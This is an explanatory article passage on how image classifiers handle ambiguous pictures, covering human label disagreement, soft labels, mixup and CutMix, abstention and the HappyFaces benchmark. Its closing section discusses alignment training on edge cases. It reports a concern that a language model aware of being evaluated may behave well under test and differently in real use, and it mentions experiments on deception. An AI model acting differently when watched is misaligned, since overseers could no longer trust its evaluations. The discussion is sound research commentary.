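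Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the digit experiment in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated images for which one classifier gave two digits equal probability, and others on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. They then collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. People disagreed on more than half of the images.

Before a VGG network was trained on people's answers, its uncertainty was almost unrelated to theirs. The rank correlation between the two was 0.08, where 1 would mean that they put the images in the same order. Training on the answers raised it to 0.74, so the network could learn which images divide people. The initial correlation may be so low partly because Wei and colleagues had chosen images that confuse classifiers, which leaves little variation in the network's uncertainty. Each image also had only about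 six answers, so the share of answers for each class is only a rough estimate.

### Ducks, elephants and rabbits

In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured where people and classifiers switch from one class to the other. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a list of numbers computed from a caption. They mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70 percent rabbit. For each proportion, they made ten pictures at each of six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the caption. This gave 300 duck-rabbit pictures, and they made 300 elephant-rabbit pictures the same way.

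Hu and colleagues showed people each picture for half a second and asked them to choose one of the two animals. They analysed the answers of 19 people for the rabbit-duck pictures and 20 others for the rabbit-elephant pictures. They also tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, but no models that handle both text and pictures. For each classifier, they averaged the probabilities of ImageNet's rabbit classes, did the same for the other animal's classes, and rescaled the two averages to sum to one.

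The switching point is the percentage of rabbit in the mixture at which half of the answers are "rabbit". The table gives its range over the six guidance scales. A lower switching point means that less rabbit was needed to get that answer half the time.

| | Duck-rabbit | Elephant-rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.9–49.4 | 48.1–52.6 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 42.7–45.5 | 43.9–49.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.6–43.3 | 47.3–49.3 |
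| ResNet-50 | 40.0–44.3 | 47.8–52.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 39.6–44.6 | 44.7–49.1 |
| CORnet-S | 39.9–43.0 | 45.3–51.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.5–43.5 | 46.2–51.7 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 38.2–43.1 | 46.4–49.5 |
| AlexNet | 36.2–46.4 | 50.6–53.1 |

For ducks, every classifier switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did at every guidance scale, usually by 3 to 10 percentage points. Most people would see a mixture with 45 percent rabbit as slightly more like a duck, while most of the classifiers would label it a rabbit. For elephants, the differences were smaller and less regular. AlexNet leaned slightly towards "elephant", and at some guidance scales several classifiers were closer to the halfway point than people were.

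The point where people switch labels is a better reference than the halfway point, which is halfway only between the numbers for two captions. The list of classes may also explain part of the gap. ImageNet has no general class for ducks, so Hu and colleagues used "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and a half-duck may resemble neither. The classifiers came much closer to people on elephants, where ImageNet's two classes cover most of the animals. On pure pictures of ducks and rabbits, seven of the classifiers made no mistakes in 120 images and AlexNet made one, so they can recognise a generated duck, but this doesn't show how well the two duck classes fit a mixture.

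People also changed their answers more gradually than ResNet-50 did. Near the switching point, one more percentage point of rabbit in a duck-rabbit mixture raised the share of "rabbit" answers by about 4 to 7 points for people and 5 to 9 for ResNet-50. The classifier's answers were therefore split between duck and rabbit over a narrower range of mixtures.

### What repeated training runs show

Someone without many human answers for an image might train the same network several times and check whether the runs give it the same label. The runs differ only in random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. If their labels differ, the training data don't determine the image's label.

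Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, compared 13 variants of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The variants differed, for example, in their random starting weights, the order of the training pictures, the learning rate or the architecture. All 13 were right on 48.2 percent of the validation images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3 percent. Whether the model was right depended on the variant for only the other 37.5 percent.

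This is far more agreement than chance would produce. The networks' average accuracy was 69 percent, so if their errors had been independent and every image equally hard, all 13 would have been right on 0.8 percent of the images (0.69¹³). Changing the architecture altered the pattern of errors about as little as small random differences in the hardware's calculations did. When Meding and colleagues kept only images of moderate difficulty, many pairs of networks agreed little more than chance would predict.

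The data therefore determine most of the results, but do not always lead to a correct label. The study recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so networks that all got an image wrong may have given it different labels. Meding and colleagues think errors in the dataset explain few of the images that every network got wrong, but they found those errors with an automatic tool. ReImageNet's annotators later judged about 12 percent of the labels wrong, so errors may explain more of these images than Meding and colleagues think.

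Agreement between networks also doesn't show that an image is clear to people. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks from three families on CIFAR-10 and compared their labels with the human labels in CIFAR-10H. On 50.4 percent of the images, all eight networks agreed but people didn't.

That figure overstates the problem, because an image counts even if only one of about 51 people dissented. The average spread of answers in CIFAR-10H is roughly what two dissenters would produce, and some dissenters may have clicked the wrong button. The networks' shared label was also wrong on only eight of the 5,044 images. The rank correlation between each network's uncertainty and the spread of human answers is stronger evidence, and it was only 0.24 to 0.35. Using disagreement among the eight networks' labels instead gave a correlation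 of 0.32, no better than the best single networks.

On photographs of facial expressions, where people disagreed much more, the correlations for single networks were between 0.41 and 0.55. Those networks were trained on the majority answer from several people for each picture, which may have raised the correlations.

A tester who repeats the training should look at the probabilities as well as the labels. The table shows three invented outcomes of ten runs for the small person in the hat.

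| Probability of "child" | Average | Runs that output "child" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in all ten runs | 0.60 | 10 | The networks have learned that the picture is uncertain |
| 0.99 in six runs, 0.01 in four | 0.60 | 6 | The data leave the label to chance |
| 0.99 in all ten runs | 0.99 | 10 | The data fix the label, whether or not it is right |

When six training runs confidently label an image "child" and four confidently label it "adult", their average closely matches the shares of people who chose each label. But anyone who uses only one of these networks gets a confident label when another run would have given the opposite one.

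### When people's answers are the wrong target

Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of something else. This is convincing for the duck-rabbit mixtures, because no fact settles whether such a picture shows a duck or a rabbit, and how people see it is the only standard available.

The argument is weaker for the small person in the hat, because that person has an actual age. The 60 percent figure estimates how likely the next person asked is to say "child", not how likely the person in the picture is to be a child. If records showed that 90 out of 100 people in such photographs were adults, a user who needs to know their ages would want the network to give "child" a probability of 0.1.

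People can also share a mistake. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) includes a CIFAR-10H picture of a black cat's face that people often mistook for the horns of a deer. Asking 500 people instead of 50 would only measure more precisely how often people make that mistake. When Pavlovic and colleagues collected new answers for part of MNIST, the majority answer differed from the original label for about 3 percent of the digits, although the original labels came from the writing process. A bank that reads the amounts on cheques needs the digit the writer meant, even if most readers see another.

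Some pictures take expertise to label, so Hockerts and colleagues tested their camera-trap networks on images that an expert had classified. Others have tried to estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to the reliable ones. Lefort and colleagues combine such estimates with a measure of how difficult each image is for a network, and leave the most ambiguous 1 to 10 percent out of training. Weighting helps against careless or unskilled annotators, but weights based on how well annotators agree with one another can't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make.

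Even removing careless annotators affects the soft labels. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their 400 participants for failing checks, while Peterson and colleagues excluded 14 of 2,571. Stricter checks probably reduce the measured disagreement, so two studies could give the same picture different soft labels.

People may also disagree about what a label means rather than what the image shows. Suppose everyone can see that the person in the hat is about 15. Some annotators count a 15-year-old as a child and others don't, so the soft label is 0.6 even though nobody is unsure what the picture shows. A written definition of "child" would remove that disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve disagreement caused by a blurred picture.

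When people must choose one label, an even split can come from people who are all unsure or from two groups who are certain of different labels. Changing the form of the question can help separate these cases. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit, so someone could accept two digits or express doubt about one.

In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), people who saw an image a second time gave the same label 83 percent of the time, but for one picture of a boy, 71 percent changed their answer. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from individuals changing their own answers. But Wei and colleagues also found lasting differences between people. When they adjusted a network to one person's earlier answers, it usually predicted that person's new answers better than a network trained on the whole group, by about 5 percentage points on average.

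*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises a different objection, that matching the human shares doesn't measure how good a network's decisions are. It proposes using disagreement to set the penalty for each error. In a simple version with invented numbers, the penalty could be the gap between the shares of people who chose each label. Labelling the 60–40 picture "adult" would then carry a penalty of 0.2, while a mistake on a picture that people split 98 to 2 would carry a penalty of 0.96. This approach suits a classifier whose users see only the label, not the probabilities.

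For the small person in the hat, the tester should first look for a record of who is in the photograph, because a known age overrides any vote. If there is no record, the tester should define "child" by age before collecting answers, allow "unsure" as an answer, and show some pictures twice. If people still split 60 to 40, those shares are a reasonable target for the network's probabilities, and a network that gives "child" 0.99 is more confident than the picture justifies.

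## Changing how a network labels border cases

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures of children in cowboy hats "cowboy hat", and its owner is unhappy with that. The right change depends on what the owner wants instead. Someone who runs a photo archive may want both labels, while someone sorting a family album wants "child". Someone who runs an age-checking service may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

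### Giving both labels

If both labels are right, the problem is the softmax, because raising one class's score lowers the others. The remedy is to train a separate yes/no score for each class, set a threshold for each, and output every class whose score is above its threshold. In the first section's invented example, the separate scores for the child in the hat were 98 percent for "child", 95 for "cowboy hat" and 12 for "dog". With every threshold at 50 percent, the output is "child" and "cowboy hat". The empty field, with scores of 12, 5 and 0.03 percent, gets no label.

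The thresholds can differ between classes. Let *F* be the cost of a false label and *M* the cost of a missing one. If a class applies with probability *p*, adding its label costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and leaving it out costs *pM*. Adding it is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A privacy service might consider a missed child nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold for "child" should be 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The picture of the empty field scored 12 percent, so it also gets the label "child". With a lower threshold, the service misses fewer children but gets more false alarms like this one.

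The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that a class scored at 0.1 applies about one time in ten. If they aren't, the tester can try several thresholds on held-out images with complete labels and keep the one with the lowest total penalty for errors.

Long class lists cause a further problem in training. The usual loss adds −ln *s* for each class that is present and −ln(1 − *s*) for each class that is absent, where *s* is the score. *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations* (2026) describes a collection with 2,384 classes and an average of 8 to 12 labels per image. Over 99 percent of the training signal came from absent classes that the network already scored near zero. Asymmetric loss reduces this share by multiplying the loss for each absent class by a power of its score. With an illustrative exponent of 2, an absent class scored at 0.05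 keeps 0.25 percent of its loss, while one scored at 0.9 keeps 81 percent.

### When the second label is missing

Separate scores work best when every training image has all its labels, but many collections store only one per image. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) describes the common shortcut of treating every unrecorded class as absent. This penalises the network for recognising things that are in the picture. For example, if a picture of a child has only the label "cowboy hat", it becomes a training example of a picture without a child.

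In the invented collection of 900 child images and 100 hat images, 49 images contain both objects, but 40 of these are labeled only "cowboy hat" and 9 only "child". For images like these, the loss for each class is lowest when its score equals the share of them that have its label. The scores therefore settle near 0.18 for "child" and 0.82 for "cowboy hat", the same probabilities that a softmax would learn. With thresholds of 0.5, the output is still "cowboy hat" alone. Asymmetric loss doesn't help much here, because it keeps most of the penalty for giving a high score to an unlabeled child.

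The most reliable fix is to add the missing labels. In this collection, that means finding the 40 images that need "child" and the 9 that need "cowboy hat". Nobody can check every image for thousands of classes, so researchers have looked for ways to train on incomplete labels. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) reports that training with one label per image can give results competitive with full labelling, using about a tenth as many labels. According to *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025), the dominant approach since then has been to guess the missing labels, sometimes with the help of CLIP. Other methods ignore the penalty for predicting an unlabelled class when there is reason to doubt that the class is absent.

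*Webly Supervised Multi-Label Recognition* (2026) uses a simple form of guessing. The network first trains for five epochs on rough labels. The program then compares the network's score for each class in each image with two thresholds. It marks the class as present if the score is above the upper threshold, marks it as absent if the score is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves the label unchanged.

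This procedure could fail on the child in the hat. If the rough labels have already taught the network to give "child" a low score whenever a hat is visible, the correction would keep the child marked as absent. Guesses from CLIP avoid this circularity, but CLIP tends to favour the largest object, so it might find the children in the hat images more readily than the hats in the child images. The problem is still open, and *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (November 2026) deals with collections whose single recorded label names the most prominent object.

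### Writing down a rule for one label

If users need a single label, someone has to decide which one it should be. For a family album, the rule might be "Label the picture 'child' if any part of a real child is visible, whatever the child is wearing, and 'cowboy hat' only if no child is visible." The word "real" excludes dolls and posters, and "any part" includes a child half hidden behind an adult. A hat shop would instead label the picture "cowboy hat" whenever any part of a real cowboy hat is visible.

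The next step is to apply the rule to the training images that show both objects. In the invented collection, 40 images move from "cowboy hat" to "child", which leaves 940 child images and 60 hat images. All 49 images that show both objects now have the label "child", so the estimated probability of "cowboy hat" for a new image of this kind falls from 0.82 to nearly zero. Class weights and logit adjustment can't replace this relabeling. For a model that takes written instructions, putting the rule in the prompt may be enough.

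A network can memorise 49 images without learning the rule, so the tester should add more, with varied hats, ages and settings, and keep some out of training for a final test. The new images should also keep the network from learning a wrong rule. For example, if all the remaining hat images show hats on shelves, the network could learn that a hat on a head means "child" and give that label to an adult in a cowboy hat. Adding pictures of adults in cowboy hats, labelled "cowboy hat", would prevent this.

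Annotators also need practice with the rule. For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues had annotators study approved examples and then label a set of deliberately confusing classes, and checked those labels against a quality threshold. Later they gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check whether their labels agreed, though some annotators found out when they discussed difficult pictures with each other. Kisel and colleagues showed annotators a network's top 20 predictions for each image, because nobody can remember hundreds of classes. Annotators looking for only two classes don't need these predictions, which may bias their labels.

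### Mixed training images

Collecting real pictures of children in cowboy hats takes time. Two widely used training methods automatically combine existing images instead. Their inventors designed them to improve general accuracy, not to settle border cases.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two training images, *x*₁ and *x*₂, pixel by pixel and blend their labels in the same proportion:

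image = λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂

label = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each *y* is a list with 1 for the image's class and 0 for every other class. If λ is 0.8, a picture of a child and a picture of a cowboy hat are blended into one image in which the hat is faint, and the label is 0.8 "child" and 0.2 "cowboy hat".

On ImageNet, mixup reduced a ResNet-50's error rate from 23.6 to 22.1 percent with 200 epochs of training, but only from 23.5 to 23.3 percent with 90. Strong mixing made the networks underfit. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks on blends of two CIFAR-10 images and found that mixup made them less likely to name a class that was in neither image.

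Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20 percent of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones, the final test error was 16.6 percent with ordinary training and 6.4 percent with mixup. Those errors were random, but the labels of pictures that fit two classes can follow a pattern. If the training labels for children in hats are consistently "cowboy hat", a network can learn that pattern without memorising individual images.

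Mixing can shift a network's probabilities even where ordinary training gets them right. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the original training loss, but shows that it does minimise that loss under fairly mild conditions. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single input number, where one class makes up a quarter of the examples at −1 and three quarters at 1. A sigmoid fitted to those two points gives that class a probability of 0.634 at 0.5, while mixup's average target there is 0.625. The difference is small here, but it means the two kinds of training have different solutions.

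In CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced, the program cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it over the same area of another. The label formula is the same, but λ is now the share of the first image that remains uncovered:

λ = 1 − (area of the patch / area of the image)

CutMix reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.7 to 21.4 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for mixup under the same training schedule.

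### Why area is a poor measure

If a patch from a picture of a cowboy hat covers 20 percent of a picture of a child, the CutMix label is 0.8 "child" and 0.2 "cowboy hat". To match it, a softmax network's logit for "child" must be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than its logit for "cowboy hat". The label is the same whether the patch shows the whole hat or only the wall behind it.

In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) keep the pasted images and correct the labels. Before training, the segmentation program SAM3 marks which pixels of each image belong to the labelled object. In one version, each class's share of the label is its share of the visible object pixels. The other version first divides the number of visible pixels of each object by the object's full size, so a small hat can count as much as a large child.

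In the table, the child takes up 18 percent of its picture, and the hat takes up 9 percent of its own picture. Each cell lists the target for "child" first and the target for "cowboy hat" second. The numbers are invented.

| What the 20 percent patch does | CutMix | Visible object pixels | Visible share of each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows only wall and misses the child | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
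| Shows two thirds of the hat and hides a third of the child | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Shows the whole hat and hides the whole child | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |

Nauen and colleagues compared the area-based labels with labels based on visible object pixels and found an average difference of 21.5 percentage points. In 13.3 percent of the mixed ImageNet images, the patch showed none of its object, but that object's class still received an average of 15.3 percent of the label. In another 3.7 percent, the patch completely hid the other image's object, whose class still received an average of 45.4 percent. These errors were most common for small objects, which suggests that they would affect a class such as "cowboy hat" more than "child".

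An earlier correction, *TdAttenMix* (2025), bases half the label on area and half on where a network's attention falls. If the patch shows only wall and gets no attention, "cowboy hat" still receives 10 percent of the label, which is half the original error.

The next table gives results for networks that Nauen and colleagues trained from scratch, averaged over three datasets and two network sizes. DeiT is a vision transformer. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. All figures are percentages. The last row uses the version that adjusts for object size.

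| Training images | Accuracy, ResNet | Accuracy, DeiT | Calibration error, ResNet | Calibration error, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 72.1 | 61.7 | 9.3 | 14.8 |
| mixup | 74.1 | 67.7 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| CutMix | 75.3 | 74.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| CutMix with corrected labels | 76.3 | 75.9 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The corrected labels add one to two points to CutMix's accuracy and roughly halve its calibration error. PuzzleMix, a much slower method that chooses which parts of the images to combine, came within 0.1 points of the corrected labels on ResNets and did slightly better than them when fine-tuning a DeiT on aircraft, cars and birds.

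Better labels may explain only part of the gain. Nauen and colleagues also calculated labels from the wrong masks, taken from images of other classes. On one dataset of small images, the wrong masks still gave about 60 percent of the gain over CutMix, for both a ResNet-50 and a DeiT. This may be because labels based on masks, even wrong ones, are more often close to 0 or 1, so the two classes compete less. An earlier method that strengthens the training signal for mixed images without changing their labels also improved on CutMix.

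None of these results show how the networks label real pictures of two objects. Even a corrected label teaches the network to divide its probability according to what is visible, but under the family album's rule, "child" should get 1.0 whenever a child is visible. A tester who wants to teach that rule with pasted hats should set the labels by the rule. If the network scores each class separately, both targets can be 1.

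### Leaving the decision to a person

Some pictures remain too uncertain for the program to label by itself. It can then abstain, or pass the picture to a person. Let *E* be the cost of a wrong label and *A* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the leading class has probability *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, so asking is cheaper when

*p* < 1 − *A*/*E*

If an error costs $10 and asking costs $1, the program should ask whenever its highest probability is below 0.9. If someone is waiting for the answer and the delay raises the cost of asking to $4, the threshold falls to 0.6.

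The table shows how a tester could check the first threshold on 1,000 held-out pictures. The counts are invented, and the person always answers correctly.

| Ask below | Pictures sent to a person | Errors among the rest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 83 | $830 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 45 | $550 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 17 | $420 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | $630 |

The two possible errors often have different costs. Suppose the age-checking service loses $20 when it labels a child "adult" and $2 when it labels an adult "child". If asking still costs $1, the service should answer "child" when the probability of "child" is above 0.5, answer "adult" when it is below 0.05, and ask in between. It should therefore label the small person in the hat "child" without asking, since the probability is 0.6.

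Asking a person works poorly when the network is overconfident, because it will report 0.99 for pictures that it should pass on. The person may also be unable to help. If people split 60 to 40 on a picture and the truth follows the same odds, one person's answer will be wrong 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). At $10 per error and $1 per question, asking costs $5.80 on average, while accepting the network's answer at 0.6 costs $4. Asking makes sense only if the person has information that the network lacks, such as the photographer's records.

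A near-even softmax split would also send a clear picture of a child in a hat to a person. Here the program lacks a rule for choosing between the two labels. Asking about each such picture separately wastes the person's time when a single answer could settle them all.

### HappyFaces

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a benchmark for this kind of question that the company Aligned AI released in 2022. Every picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled training pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD", so the labels fit the expression and the word equally well. A second, unlabelled set of training pictures includes some in which the two conflict, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD".

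The task is to produce two classifiers, one for each rule. A person can then look at a picture that the two classifiers label differently and choose the rule for all future pictures by saying which label is right.

The same problem can arise with children and hats. Suppose every "child" picture shows a bareheaded child and every "cowboy hat" picture shows a hat by itself. A network could learn to answer "child" whenever a child is present, or "cowboy hat" whenever a hat is present. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, and they conflict only when a child wears a cowboy hat.

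The benchmark is harder when the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures that contain a conflict, is low. The four combinations are equally common in the test pictures, so if both classifiers read only the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, for an average of 0.75. Scores therefore mean little unless they are above 0.75. Aligned AI's best result was 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent, and its average over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent was 0.903. The company hadn't yet published its method.

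It compared that method with DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled pictures, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence. DivDis then obtains labels for the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In Lee and colleagues' example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and labelling one picture of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between an animal classifier and a background classifier. In tests where two features always agreed in training, DivDis with four such labels beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

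DivDis works best on HappyFaces at a mix rate of around 50 percent, where the word gives no information about the expression. At 10 percent, the word matches the expression in 90 percent of the pictures. Two correct classifiers would then agree most of the time, so the penalty would push them away from the correct answers.

A later method avoids that assumption. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train two heads to disagree only on the pictures where they already disagree most. The user controls the number of these pictures by setting a minimum mix rate. The table gives their results, in percent, for pictures of land birds and waterbirds whose backgrounds usually match the bird. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

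| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, minimum mix rate 10% | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| ACE, minimum mix rate 50% | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

ACE recovers the background rule far better than DivDis does with the right setting, but with the lower setting its worst-group accuracy is hardly better than ordinary training's. Across six datasets, the higher setting did poorly when the true mix rate was below 50 percent. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the rate without labels, but call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about an irrelevant feature. A separate study, *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, also found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the data.

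Readers of the HappyFaces announcement raised several objections. One reader argued that the benchmark tests clustering more than the ability to handle unfamiliar situations. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and build both classifiers by assigning the other two groups to the classes in the two possible ways. The reader didn't expect this method to win, because the sorting step ignores the labels, but it shows that the task is narrower than the announcement suggests. The task also specifies exactly two rules to find, while many more may fit a real dataset.

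Another reader asked what would stop someone from cropping the pictures to train one classifier on the word and another on the face. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses human knowledge of what the features are. The first critic pointed out that a customer would want a safety product to use such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and described the benchmark as a simplified model of a tool that alerts engineers when features that used to appear together no longer do.

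Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, applied the company's approach to photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. A fine-tuned CLIP model separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness but failed on more varied ones. The company's program found a second classifier that recognised the tanks. The post gives no technical details, and when a reader asked for them, the reply referred to a forthcoming paper. This example is therefore weaker evidence than the published tests of ACE.

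### Edge cases in alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. In January 2026, a researcher who had worked on an object-recognition network argued, using forks as an example, that developers should deliberately include edge cases in this training.

Suppose a network learns to recognize forks from pictures of three-tined and five-tined ones. A four-tined fork is new but lies between the training examples. A fork with two or six tines lies outside their range in number of tines but otherwise resembles them. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several ways at once. The remedy is to decide which of these cases should count as forks, then add them all to the training set with those labels.

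The researcher suggests doing the same for language models, whose alignment training consists mostly of conversations and small tasks. Developers would generate scenarios about rarer and more serious decisions, such as whether to evade human control, and vary the irrelevant details so that the model learns what matters. The researcher says the comparison with vision is loose and expects the method to help only when combined with others.

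The point about writing a rule also applies to models that follow instructions. If developers don't decide what a model should do when two instructions conflict, its behaviour will depend on whatever the training data happen to favour, just as an image classifier's does when nobody has decided how to label children in hats.

Other parts apply less well to language models. A tester can count tines and photograph a fork with six of them, but nobody knows how to list the ways ethical decisions differ. One reader pointed out that the idea of cases lying between or outside the training examples comes from two-dimensional maps, and it can mislead in the thousands of dimensions that a language model uses.

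A language model may also recognise that a scenario is a test, which the image classifiers discussed here cannot do. Another reader said Anthropic appeared to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being evaluated. The researcher agreed that this was bad news, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in real use.

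Experiments on how far alignment training generalizes have given mixed results. *Selective Generalization* reports that adding a limited set of alignment examples to the training mix didn't prevent misaligned behaviour in new situations, because the model overfitted to those examples. In another experiment, researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, and the models also became less deceptive on tests unrelated to health.
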